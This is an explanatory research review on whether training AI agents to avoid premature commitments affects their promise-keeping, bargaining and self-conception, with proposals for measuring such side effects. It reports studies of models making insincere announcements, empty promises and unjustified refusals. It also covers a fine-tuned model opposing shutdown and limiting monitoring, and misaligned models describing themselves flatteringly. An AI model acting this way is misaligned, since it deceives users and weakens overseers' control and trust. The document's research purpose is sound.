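Current models may not do what they said they would, even without restraint training. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games, each played once in groups of three to five. The prompt explained the rules, told the model to maximise its payout, and stated that the model had publicly announced a particular action. It also gave the other players' announcements. The model then chose its real action in private, and on average this differed from the announced one in 56.6% of scenarios.

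Much of this figure comes from the design of the games. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. A contributed token returns at most half a token to its owner, so each player always does best by contributing nothing. The experimenters tested every combination of announcements, from zero tokens to five. A player that ignored its own announcement and always contributed nothing would deviate in five cases out of six, or 83% of the time, which is the rate at which GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini deviated. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, and each always does better by ordering the expensive dish. A player that always ordered it, whatever it had announced, would deviate 50% of the time, and both models deviated at exactly that rate in every group size.

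These two models seem to have played those games as if there had been no announcement, which is different from breaking a promise more than half the time. The model with the lowest overall rate, Qwen3-30B at 29.4%, never deviated in the public goods game, but it may have been either honouring its announcement or merely repeating the number in its prompt. In about 80% of cases in another game, it passed up a change that would have raised its own payoff without harming the group.

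The models' choices are consistent with paying some attention to who would suffer. They took profitable deviations 72.9% of the time when doing so wouldn't hurt the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would. But these two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games, so something else about the games could explain the gap.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations on a scale from 1, where the model never mentions the announcement, to 5, where it reasons strategically about it. For most models, most deviations scored low. The team concluded that models typically deviate because they pursue payoff without reflection, rather than because they set out to deceive. Since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

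### Do the announcements count as promises?

By Searle's conditions, the announcements mostly weren't promises. The experimenters wrote them, so the model never intended to take on an obligation. The experimenters also defined them as costless and non-binding, which economists call *cheap talk*, although the model isn't told in the published prompt whether its announcement is binding. Announcing an action is also a weaker act than promising it, and people expect some bluffing in a game.

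A promise also requires that the hearer want the act done. If a player says it will order the expensive dish but orders the cheap one, everybody saves money and nobody at the table has a complaint. The 56.6% figure includes deviations like this. Announcing a contribution of five tokens to the pool is more like a promise, because the other players want the tokens and may count on them.

Neither Searle's account of insincere promises nor Scanlon's principle supports the study, because the model wasn't the speaker. Searle holds that an insincere promise is still a promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention. On his view, a model would be bound by a promise it didn't mean, but only if it had made the promise itself. Scanlon's principle applies to people who voluntarily lead others to expect something, so it doesn't cover this case either.

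The other reply is that assigning the announcements let Shi and colleagues give every model the same choices. They argue that models which abandon assigned commitments would probably abandon their own too. This is plausible but far from certain, since people often feel less bound by statements that someone else wrote for them. The design does resemble one common situation, in which an agent reads in its notes that it promised a customer a refund in an earlier session. The customer will expect the agent to honour that promise even though the agent doesn't remember making it.

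Even if the rate rose after restraint training, the cause would be unclear. The model might treat its announcements as less binding, or it might have become better at finding the most profitable move.

### Announcements the models wrote themselves

In the sequel, *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 write their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and chose an action after seeing the others' announcements. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others.

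The same model could be honest in one game and hardly ever honest in another. Playing with copies of itself, Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, but it broke 61.9% in a game where someone has to volunteer to accept a lower reward. GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7% of its announcements, depending on the game. A single figure for how often a model keeps its word would therefore depend almost entirely on which games were chosen.

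Most of the deviations were planned: the agent wrote one action in its private plan, announced another, and then followed the plan. Where agents deviated most often, over 90% of deviations were of this kind. The model wrote these plans on request, and they may not reflect what drove its choice. The request also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

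In a planned deviation, an agent announces a choice it doesn't intend to make, which is an insincere promise in Searle's theory. An agent whose restraint training spilled over into its promises would instead mean what it announced and change its mind later. Shi and colleagues count such cases separately, as impulsive deviations. These were common only for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where they made up 27.9% of all choices. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements in that game were planned. If restraint training has this effect, the impulsive rate should rise even if the planned rate stays the same.

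Frequent deviation from announcements didn't always do harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each per round, compared with 2.00 for groups of GPT-5.2 agents, which broke nearly as many announcements but ordered the expensive dish. Honesty didn't guarantee cooperation. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds, both were announcing the expensive dish truthfully, and they trusted each other more although their earnings hadn't changed.

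The earnings gap between models that treat announcements as binding and models that don't was largest in the Diner's Dilemma. A lone Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama relied on the others' announcements that they would order the cheap dish, and ordered it too. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish, since it also did so when playing with copies of itself. But it did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing all the others, which fits the idea that it relied on their announcements.

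This complicates the reliance example, which assumes that the partner knows how often the agent keeps its word. If restraint training led a model to treat its announcements as provisional instead of binding, partners who still thought they were binding would keep relying on it. Ten rounds of experience didn't close the earnings gap in these games.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Making fewer promises can be an improvement, because chatbots often offer to do things they have no means of doing. In Searle's account, a speaker who sincerely intends to do something must believe it is possible, but a chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* calls this an empty commitment, a promise that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out.

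The study gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and varied which tools they had. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models failed in 45.9% of their responses. Most of these failures were empty promises, and the rest were claims to have already done the task. The automatic checker sometimes misclassified honest refusals as empty promises, but the failure rate was still at least 31.5% after a correction for this. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses, though it also judged its own answers. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

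A restraint-trained model with no tools would rightly do better on this test by making fewer promises. Once it has a scheduler, it should promise the reminder and set it. The small models with one failed in 14.8% of responses. Excluding replies that mainly asked for details, 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call were made without one.

One fix in the study resembles an instruction to practise restraint. It told the models never to promise a later action they hadn't scheduled, and to admit plainly when no tool could help. When the models had no tools, this cut failures by 40.6 percentage points. When they had a scheduler, it cut failures by only 4.4 points, and refusals of requests they could have fulfilled rose by 8.8 points. The models also became no more likely to make the tool call needed to keep a promise. This evidence comes closest so far to showing the first spillover, since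 an instruction aimed at bad promises also suppressed good ones. However, the instruction was a prompt rather than training, and it affected some models much more than others.

A different fix, which checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones, worked better. With a scheduler, it cut failures by 12.5 points and raised needless refusals by only 0.8 points.

### Who can end a promise

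Some promises should also end before the agent has carried them out. Under Scanlon's principle, the *promisee*, the person who received the promise, can consent to the promise not being kept. H. L. A. Hart similarly thought that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over what the promisor does in that one matter. This explains why the promisee, and not the promisor, can end the promise.

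In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow this rule in a simulated office chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the shared assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Then Alice, a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot cancels the request. By default, only Alice and the colleague she named can release the assistant, regardless of rank, although company policy can give others that power.

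An agent can go wrong by dropping the promise on the word of somebody with no right to cancel it, or by carrying it out after Alice has cancelled. It can also drop a promise that nobody cancelled. The rates below are for agents without an explicit policy on who may cancel:

| Model | Dropped though nobody cancelled | Dropped, without asking Alice, on the word of someone with no right to cancel | Carried out after Alice cancelled directly |
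|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |

The first column is the most important baseline for restraint, because an agent that released itself from its promises would score high on it. Several models already do. This is partly due to one task in which Alice asks for an announcement without supplying the text, and three of the models sensibly ask for the text instead of posting. Much of the rest seems to be forgetting. At these rates, a promise from Gemma would be worth 8.8 to the partner in the reliance example, and one from Llama only 0.4. If Llama kept its promises even slightly less often, they would not be worth relying on.

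Forgetting and reopening need different remedies, and the rate alone doesn't show which one happened. An agent that forgot says nothing when the agenda becomes final, while one that reconsidered might explain that it found a better use for the room. Any comparison before and after restraint training would therefore have to include the agent's messages.

The last column shows why keeping more promises isn't always better. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. A model trained to be firmer about its promises might do this more often. The larger models dropped promises too easily. When an ordinary colleague directly told the model not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of cases and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. If restraint training also taught a model to give in, it could lose money in bargaining, and its promises to one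 person would be easier for others to cancel.

Wei and colleagues then added a short principle to the prompt, beginning "A promise belongs to the person you made it to". The share of promises dropped on the word of someone with no right to cancel them fell from 28% to 7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 64% to 37% for Qwen3.8-27B. The principle barely changed how often the smaller models carried out cancelled promises. A record of whether the promise still stood did help with cancelled promises, and when the agents kept the record themselves, four out of five stopped carrying them out.

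An agent with a more valuable task on Wednesday can also ask its colleague whether Friday would do. If the colleague agrees, the agent can do the new task without breaking its promise. Models don't yet reliably check with the person involved. When a third party reported that Alice had cancelled, four of the six models checked with her at most 10% of the time, and the best did so 44% of the time. With a policy that told them to check, the rates rose to between 49% and 100%.

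## Changes in how the model sees itself

Here, a language model's *self-conception* means three things that researchers can observe: what it writes when asked about its traits, how consistently it keeps to its default character, and whether its descriptions of itself predict what it does. None of these requires the model to have subjective experience. Restraint training could change one of them without changing the others.

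### Two lessons in the same example

A model trained to drop its ultimatum about the 60% could learn "I think before I bind myself" or "I am not the kind of agent whose word counts". The example fits both lessons, but they lead to different behaviour in conversations unrelated to bargaining.

Suppose a novelist asks the model to edit ten chapters and keep the British spelling throughout. A model that learned the first lesson agrees at once, because spelling is easy to change back, and sticks to it. Its training might show only if the novelist mentions plans to resign from a job by email tonight. The model would then ask whether the novelist could get the job back. A model that learned the second lesson might say that it can't promise consistent spelling, or it might agree and then switch to American spelling in chapter six because it decided that would sell better. Some modesty is still accurate,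 such as when a model with no memory between sessions says that it won't remember the book next month.

Marks and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. "I do not have a system prompt" and "I cannot disclose it" both protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so they expect training on it to teach the model that the Assistant is willing to lie. In the reservoir example, "I'm not able to make commitments" and "I won't install the controller before I've seen the forecast" both avoid the lock-in. If the agent has authority to sign, the first is false, and it also describes an agent whose promises don't bind anyone.

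### Why reciting a thought might change a character

This reasoning comes from the persona selection model, in which each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training leaves a probability distribution over possible characters, and the conversation narrows it further.

The theory therefore doesn't require one coherent Assistant. A model could be decisive when fixing code and evasive about contracts without contradicting the theory, which makes it hard to refute with behaviour alone. Marks and colleagues are confident that it captures an important part of how assistants behave, but unsure how much it leaves out and whether it will stay accurate as developers do more training after pre-training.

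Descriptions of an assistant can also shape how a model behaves. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model that has often read or written that its promises are provisional might likewise start to treat them that way.

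Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* uses the persona selection model to argue that training a model to recite particular thoughts will tend to affect its character far beyond the topic of those thoughts. Forethought worries mainly about inheritance, because companies train new models partly on text older models wrote. If a restrained model's reasoning is full of remarks like "nothing I say here is final", its successors could pick up that attitude without any restraint training of their own.

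Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to correct with opposing data, and abstract attitudes to be harder. By this argument, "my word doesn't count" would be harder to correct because it is an abstract attitude. But the argument depends on the theory behind it, and nobody has tested it on commitments.

The closest experiment changed a different self-description, whether the model claims to be conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious while still calling itself an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. The model's answers showed more opposition to being shut down and to having its reasoning monitored, and a stronger preference for autonomy. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute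 to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring.

A small change in self-description thus brought several related attitudes with it. But the model showed no clear change in its view of having a body or of being tested with hostile prompts. It acted on its new preferences only when asked for its own contribution, and the team saw no sabotage. The effects were weaker in the two open models they tried.

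### Asking the model what it has learned

The simplest way to find out which lesson a model has learned is to ask it, and this sometimes works. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example described them that way.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what they have learned in finer detail. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily the models were weighting each attribute. The correlations between the reported weights and those the models actually used were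 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' answers correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

A model can learn a behaviour long before it can describe it accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it as training went on. At step 1,000, the model's choices already matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). By step 3,000, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned the choices but never became good at reporting them, while a large Gemma model showed no such delay. If a developer asks a lightly trained model whether it has become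 hesitant, a "no" may therefore be uninformative.

### When self-description and conduct disagree

A model's reports about its own general character are more relevant to restraint than its reports about condos. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then on correct versions of the same material. Across 15 models, including the originals, those that behaved more harmfully also tended to rate themselves as more harmful (a rank correlation of 0.79).

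The corrective training improved the self-ratings more than the behaviour. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43. If restraint training made a model unreliable and a developer tried to repair it, the model might describe itself as reliable again well before it was.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a sharper split. They fine-tuned six copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on a different harmful dataset, and asked each copy 350 sensitive questions ten times. They also showed each copy pairs of descriptions, one of a well-behaved AI system and one of a harmful one, and asked which it resembled.

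| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | How often the model chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The last three models behaved badly but identified with the well-behaved system every time. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its answers beside an invented alternative, it claimed the real answer as its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful. The models might have been reacting to surface features of the descriptions, but this second test supports the same conclusion, and a Llama model showed a similar but weaker split.

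A preliminary analysis of the models' activations suggested why their self-assessments could diverge from their behaviour. The direction that tracked harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked self-assessment. Even when the models' self-assessments matched their behaviour, they may not have been observing themselves. They may have been playing a malicious character, which would call itself malicious just as it would give malicious advice.

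A model trained to avoid early commitments could show the same mismatch between how it describes itself and what it does. It might call itself dependable while failing to keep its promises, or say it can't be relied on at all while delivering the data every Thursday.

Ordinary models are poor at predicting themselves too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would misbehave in various situations and compared the answers with measured rates. One of the nine evaluations measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it never would. Across all nine, predictions made from a description of the situation correlated with behaviour at just 0.04. Showing models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked about as well (0.28).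 Asking models about themselves mostly made their answers more flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

This seems to clash with the correlation of 0.79 that Vaugrante and colleagues reported, but they compared models deliberately trained to be very different, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would behave worse. Self-reports might therefore show a large shift after restraint training and still be useless for predicting which promises the model will break.

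### How firmly the default character holds

Researchers can also look for a change of character in the model's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activations for each role and for its default behaviour. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the default Assistant, so a model's position along it measures how far the model is from its usual character.

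Coding and how-to questions kept the models near the default, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range on the axis reduced this behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a related protective effect. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

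A long conversation with a model about its character may itself move the model away from its default, which complicates any attempt to interview it. Asking short questions in fresh conversations should reduce this risk.

The axis also gives some reason for optimism. In Llama, the traits most similar to the default Assistant include "strategic", "patient" and "diplomatic", and "procrastinator" is among the least similar roles. A model may therefore need only a small change in character to think before it commits. Habitual stalling would need a larger change, which the axis might detect. The axis would be less help in detecting unreliable promises, because "flexible" lies near the Assistant end in Qwen, and an agent that treats its promises as flexible might not look unusual.

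Training might also blur the differences between a model's characters instead of replacing one character with another. Costa and Vicente found that after harmful fine-tuning, a large Qwen model's characters varied along fewer dimensions than those of the original model or a harmlessly trained control. Researchers could test for this by asking a restraint-trained model to play a firm negotiator and then a hesitant one. If the two now bargain alike, the model has lost some of its ability to tell characters apart, and its wavering doesn't necessarily mean it has become a hesitant character.

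### One character or several habits

If restraint training does shift the model's character, passivity, concession and weak promise-keeping need not all follow, because different characters would combine them differently. Four made-up characters, all of whom might drop an ultimatum, show this:

| Character | Routine decisions | A rival who presses hard | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient strategist | Decides when waiting gains nothing | Refuses, but stays open to better terms | Makes and keeps them |
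| Timid employee | Stalls for fear of a mistake | Gives in | Makes too many and struggles to keep them all |
| Loner who avoids ties | Decides quickly if the choice is easy to undo | Walks away | Rarely makes them |
| Waverer | Keeps changing its mind | Gives in | Makes them, then drops them when anybody objects |

Only the waverer is clearly passive, exploitable and less reliable at keeping promises, and it breaks promises mainly under pressure. If a model trained to show restraint also dropped promises when nobody had objected, that would suggest a separate habit of reopening settled questions.

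The three problems could rise together across several trained models without sharing a single cause. If light training raised each failure rate by 5 percentage points and heavy training raised each by 20, the rates would be perfectly correlated even if three unrelated habits caused them. A better comparison keeps the amount of training fixed and varies the examples. If examples of abandoning ultimatums mainly increase concession and examples of rejecting lock-in offers mainly increase stalling, the effects are at least partly separate.

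Intervening inside the model would be a more decisive test. Researchers could find the direction that restraint training added to the model's activations on questions about routine decisions, then subtract it while the model bargains or has promises to keep. If one character is responsible for the stalling, the exploitability and the broken promises, all three should shrink, and by more than when the researchers subtract a random direction of the same size. If only the stalling shrinks, the other two problems have a different source.

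In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a Qwen model to take financial risks and another to write insecure code. In each copy, they found a direction that made the model describe its habit correctly. The two directions were nearly unrelated, and using one copy's direction on the other task produced correct self-descriptions in only 10% to 22% of answers. They suggest that models may adopt separate self-aware personas for separate contexts. But they taught the two habits separately, and habits learned from the same examples of restraint could be more closely linked.

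The consciousness experiment is the best evidence that traits can emerge together. The bargaining evidence points more towards separate habits, since skill at asking for money only weakly predicted skill at keeping it, and agents that could consult a user became firmer with their rivals. A partial cluster seems the most likely outcome. Stalling and conceding may appear together, as in the timid employee, while promise-keeping would probably depend more on whether the training examples show the agent going back on its word.

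## Measuring the side effects

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* comes closest to testing the side effects of restraint training. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues changed how models respond to one type of threat, then looked for changes in the rest of the models' behavior.

### Deflecting a threat

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that somebody gives an agent so that threats will target it instead of something that matters. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats and comes to care intensely about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. If Alice refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, she is still alive. Such spheres are very rare, so the new goal should not interfere with the rest of her life.

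For this to work, Alice has to give in to threats about the sphere as often as she would have given in to death threats. Extortionists would go back to threatening her life if she gave in less often, and could exploit her more easily if she gave in more often.

Oesterheld and colleagues used burning money as the surrogate. In one of their scenarios, a scam company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. An agent that gives in to the first threat 25% of the time should give in to the second equally often.

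GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios like this, and people checked and corrected them in two rounds. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on pineapple pizzas. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats, while others gave in to pointless ones as often as to real ones. Either pattern would have made the test uninformative, so the team added instructions about which threats the models should give in to.

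The team compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to treat the burning of a threatener's money like money spent on harming the user.
- **Fine-tuning.** The training data pairs each surrogate threat with responses to the matching ordinary threat. It also includes ordinary threats with the usual responses, and pointless threats with refusals. The team trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.
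- **The three-step method.** The model works in three separate conversations. It first decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten text. If it finds no surrogate threat, it responds to the original text as usual.

Fine-tuning came closest to the intended responses, with the three-step method just behind and prompting much worse.

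### Looking for changes elsewhere

The first two side-effect tests used the same scenarios. They checked whether the models' responses to ordinary threats had stayed the same and whether the models had become more willing to give in to pointless ones.

The third test used 1,216 new scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. The fire would be an accident in 950 of them, and somebody plans it in the other 266, often as performance art. An agent that had learned to care about burning money in general might waste effort saving the banknotes. Some scenarios use the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house with cash inside, to detect models that react to the word itself.

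The team also ran standard benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. Finally, it asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, including a Machiavellian one and one that wants powerful positions.

| Test | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Three-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary threats | Clear changes | No detectable change | No detectable change |
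| Pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally no more giving in | Generally no more giving in |
| Burning money without a threat | Just over 5 points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without | About 9 points | 1 to 5 points |
| Capability benchmarks | Large losses for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Persona statements | Small changes | Little or no change | Little or no change |

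The three-step method did well because a model that correctly finds no surrogate threat then answers as if the surrogate goal didn't exist. But GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the team got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The 9-point shift after fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned models had also received the surrogate-goal prompt, and the prompt alone caused shifts of just over 5 points. Fine-tuning may therefore account for only part of the shift. The training data included ordinary and pointless threats, which the fine-tuned models handled well, but no examples of money burning without a threat.

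The persona result is weaker than it looks. The team sampled 2,200 statements but kept only the 197 that every model answered under every method. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts and none were about wanting wealth, so a model's self-conception could change a good deal without affecting its answers.

### Correcting for sampling noise

A language model can respond differently each time it sees the same scenario, so the team sampled 20 responses to each one and counted how often the model gave in. To measure change, they squared the difference between the rates before and after training, then averaged over scenarios. Squaring stops rises in some scenarios from cancelling falls in others, but it also makes random noise look like change.

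Suppose a model gives in 50% of the time, both before and after training. Each rate is estimated from 20 responses, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 / 20, or 0.0125. The squared difference between the two estimates averages twice that, 0.025, and the square root of 0.025 is about 0.16. Random sampling alone would therefore typically make an unchanged model appear to shift by about 16 percentage points, which is more than any shift in the table.

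The solution is to subtract the amount that noise is expected to add. If *a* and *b* are the observed rates and each comes from *n* responses, the corrected estimate is

(*a* − *b*)² − *a*(1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1) − *b*(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1)

If the model gave in 10 times out of 20 before training and 13 times out of 20 afterwards, the uncorrected squared difference is 0.0225. Subtracting the two corrections, which total about 0.0251, gives an estimate of −0.0026. A true squared difference can't be negative, but the estimate must be able to fall below zero so that errors in both directions cancel over many scenarios. This is how some methods got slightly negative scores for ordinary threats.

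The percentages in the table are square roots of these averages and don't show how evenly a change is spread. A model that shifts by 9 points in every scenario gets a score of 9, and so does one that shifts by 90 points in one scenario out of a hundred. For restraint, the second model might book flights as usual in 99 scenarios and almost never in the hundredth, so a report should include the worst scenarios as well as the average.

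### How far this carries over to restraint

In April 2024, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models. Each test required a single immediate decision, so an agent had no chance to stall, make a promise or break one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about indecision or promise-keeping.

It also changed a simpler behaviour, because a threat to burn money is much easier to recognise than a premature commitment. The small benchmark changes are therefore a poor predictor of the side effects of training agents to avoid early commitments.

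The choice of tests is the part worth copying, especially the scenarios that share a surface feature with the target cases but call for ordinary behaviour. For restraint, these could include a user who wants a book's "binding" repaired or a "final" draft sent today.

### A control model

A test of restraint needs at least three models: the original, a restraint-trained copy, and a control copy trained on neutral negotiations. Only a change beyond the control's counts as spillover:

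spillover = (restrained − original) − (control − original)

Suppose the original model keeps 90% of its promises, the control 87% and the restrained model 80%. Of the 10-point fall between the original and the restrained model, 3 points came from fine-tuning on negotiations and 7 are spillover. The original's score cancels out of the formula, but the original is still worth testing because users will notice the whole 10-point fall.

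Kaplan (2026) used a control of this kind in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The original Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of harmful requests. A copy trained on harmful medical advice refused 62%, and a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions refused 79%. About a third of the first copy's drop might therefore be unrelated to the harmful content, though with 35 test questions the control's drop was small enough to be noise.

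*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examined four cases in which a safety measure had made a different risk worse. Control training on maths problems raised that same risk by a smaller amount in two cases and lowered it in the other two. Where the control lowered the risk, comparing only with the original model would have understated the safety measure's side effect.

Maths problems are a poor match for negotiations, so the control for restraint should use dialogues of the same number, length and style, with the lock-in removed. The two towns would still haggle over the reservoir and ask about the forecast, but nobody would propose a controller that can't be reprogrammed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* instead keeps the prompts identical and changes only the answers. Here, a control trained to accept the same lock-in offers would learn to be hasty, and the comparison would exaggerate how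 passive the restrained model had become.

The trainers should also repeat each kind of training several times with different random seeds, because testing one agent more thoroughly can't show whether an agent trained with another seed would behave differently.

### One measure for each side effect

| Side effect | Test situation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Passivity | The agent has what it needs to decide, and the offer has a deadline | Share of decisions made in time |
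| Exploitability | A counterpart tries to get as much as it can of the agent's $100 | Share of the money lost |
| Weakened promise-keeping | The agent has made a promise, and a slightly better use of its time appears | Share of promises kept |
| Changed self-conception | In a new conversation, the model chooses which of two agents it resembles, one whose word is reliable and one whose word is always provisional | Share choosing the provisional agent |

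The deadline matters because paired tests like OMIT and AgentAbstain don't penalise slowness. To measure exploitability, the tester should try several strategies against each model and use the most successful one, since a fixed opponent might miss a new weakness. The tester should then measure that strategy again in fresh games, because the top score among several strategies will be partly due to luck. First-turn refusals are easy to measure and can serve as an early warning.

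A test of promise-keeping should have the agent itself make a promise to someone who wants it kept, because announcement games would mix reliability with skill at finding profitable moves. The tester also has to count the promises the agent declines to make. Suppose 200 people each ask for a promise. The control model promises all of them and keeps 180, or 90%. The restrained model promises only 100 and keeps 95, or 95%. Its rate is higher, but 85 fewer people get a promise that is kept.

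These four results should stay separate, because a single "spillover score" could hide a large drop in promise-keeping behind a small improvement in bargaining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall misalignment rates. In 68% of those pairs, at least one of eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible worsening.

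A fifth measurement should count premature lock-ins in new negotiations to check that the training worked, because a model that learned nothing would also have no side effects.

Every test should run with the model's step-by-step reasoning both on and off. Kaplan trained a copy of Qwen on medical advice that was 75% harmful and tested whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task needed. Its answers were indistinguishable from the control's with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A model trained against early commitments might also seem decisive with reasoning on, then become less decisive when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

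### How many trials

Suppose the control keeps 90% of its promises and the tester wants to detect a fall to 80%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of trials per model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

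where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.8, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 promises per model. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 680, while a fall to 70% takes only about 60.

The trials have to be independent. If a tester words the same promise to send a colleague some data in six ways, a model that breaks one version will probably break the others, so the six results are not separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a tester writes 33 situations in six wordings each, for 198 trials, and the results within a situation have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of trials is 198 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 57. Kaplan accounts for this by treating each underlying question, rather than each wording, as the unit of evidence. Giving all the models the same situations and comparing their results case by case usually makes the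 test more sensitive.

Testing four side effects also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Lowering each test's rate to 1.25% brings the total back to about 5%, but raises the number of trials needed to test promise-keeping from 196 to about 280. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes corrections for repeated samples and multiple comparisons.

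### When the test finds nothing

Suppose a tester runs only 50 trials per model. The control keeps 45 promises and the restrained model keeps 42, a drop of 6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 19 points to a rise of 7, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the tester can't conclude that restraint training leaves promise-keeping intact, because the data are compatible with a drop as large as 19 points.

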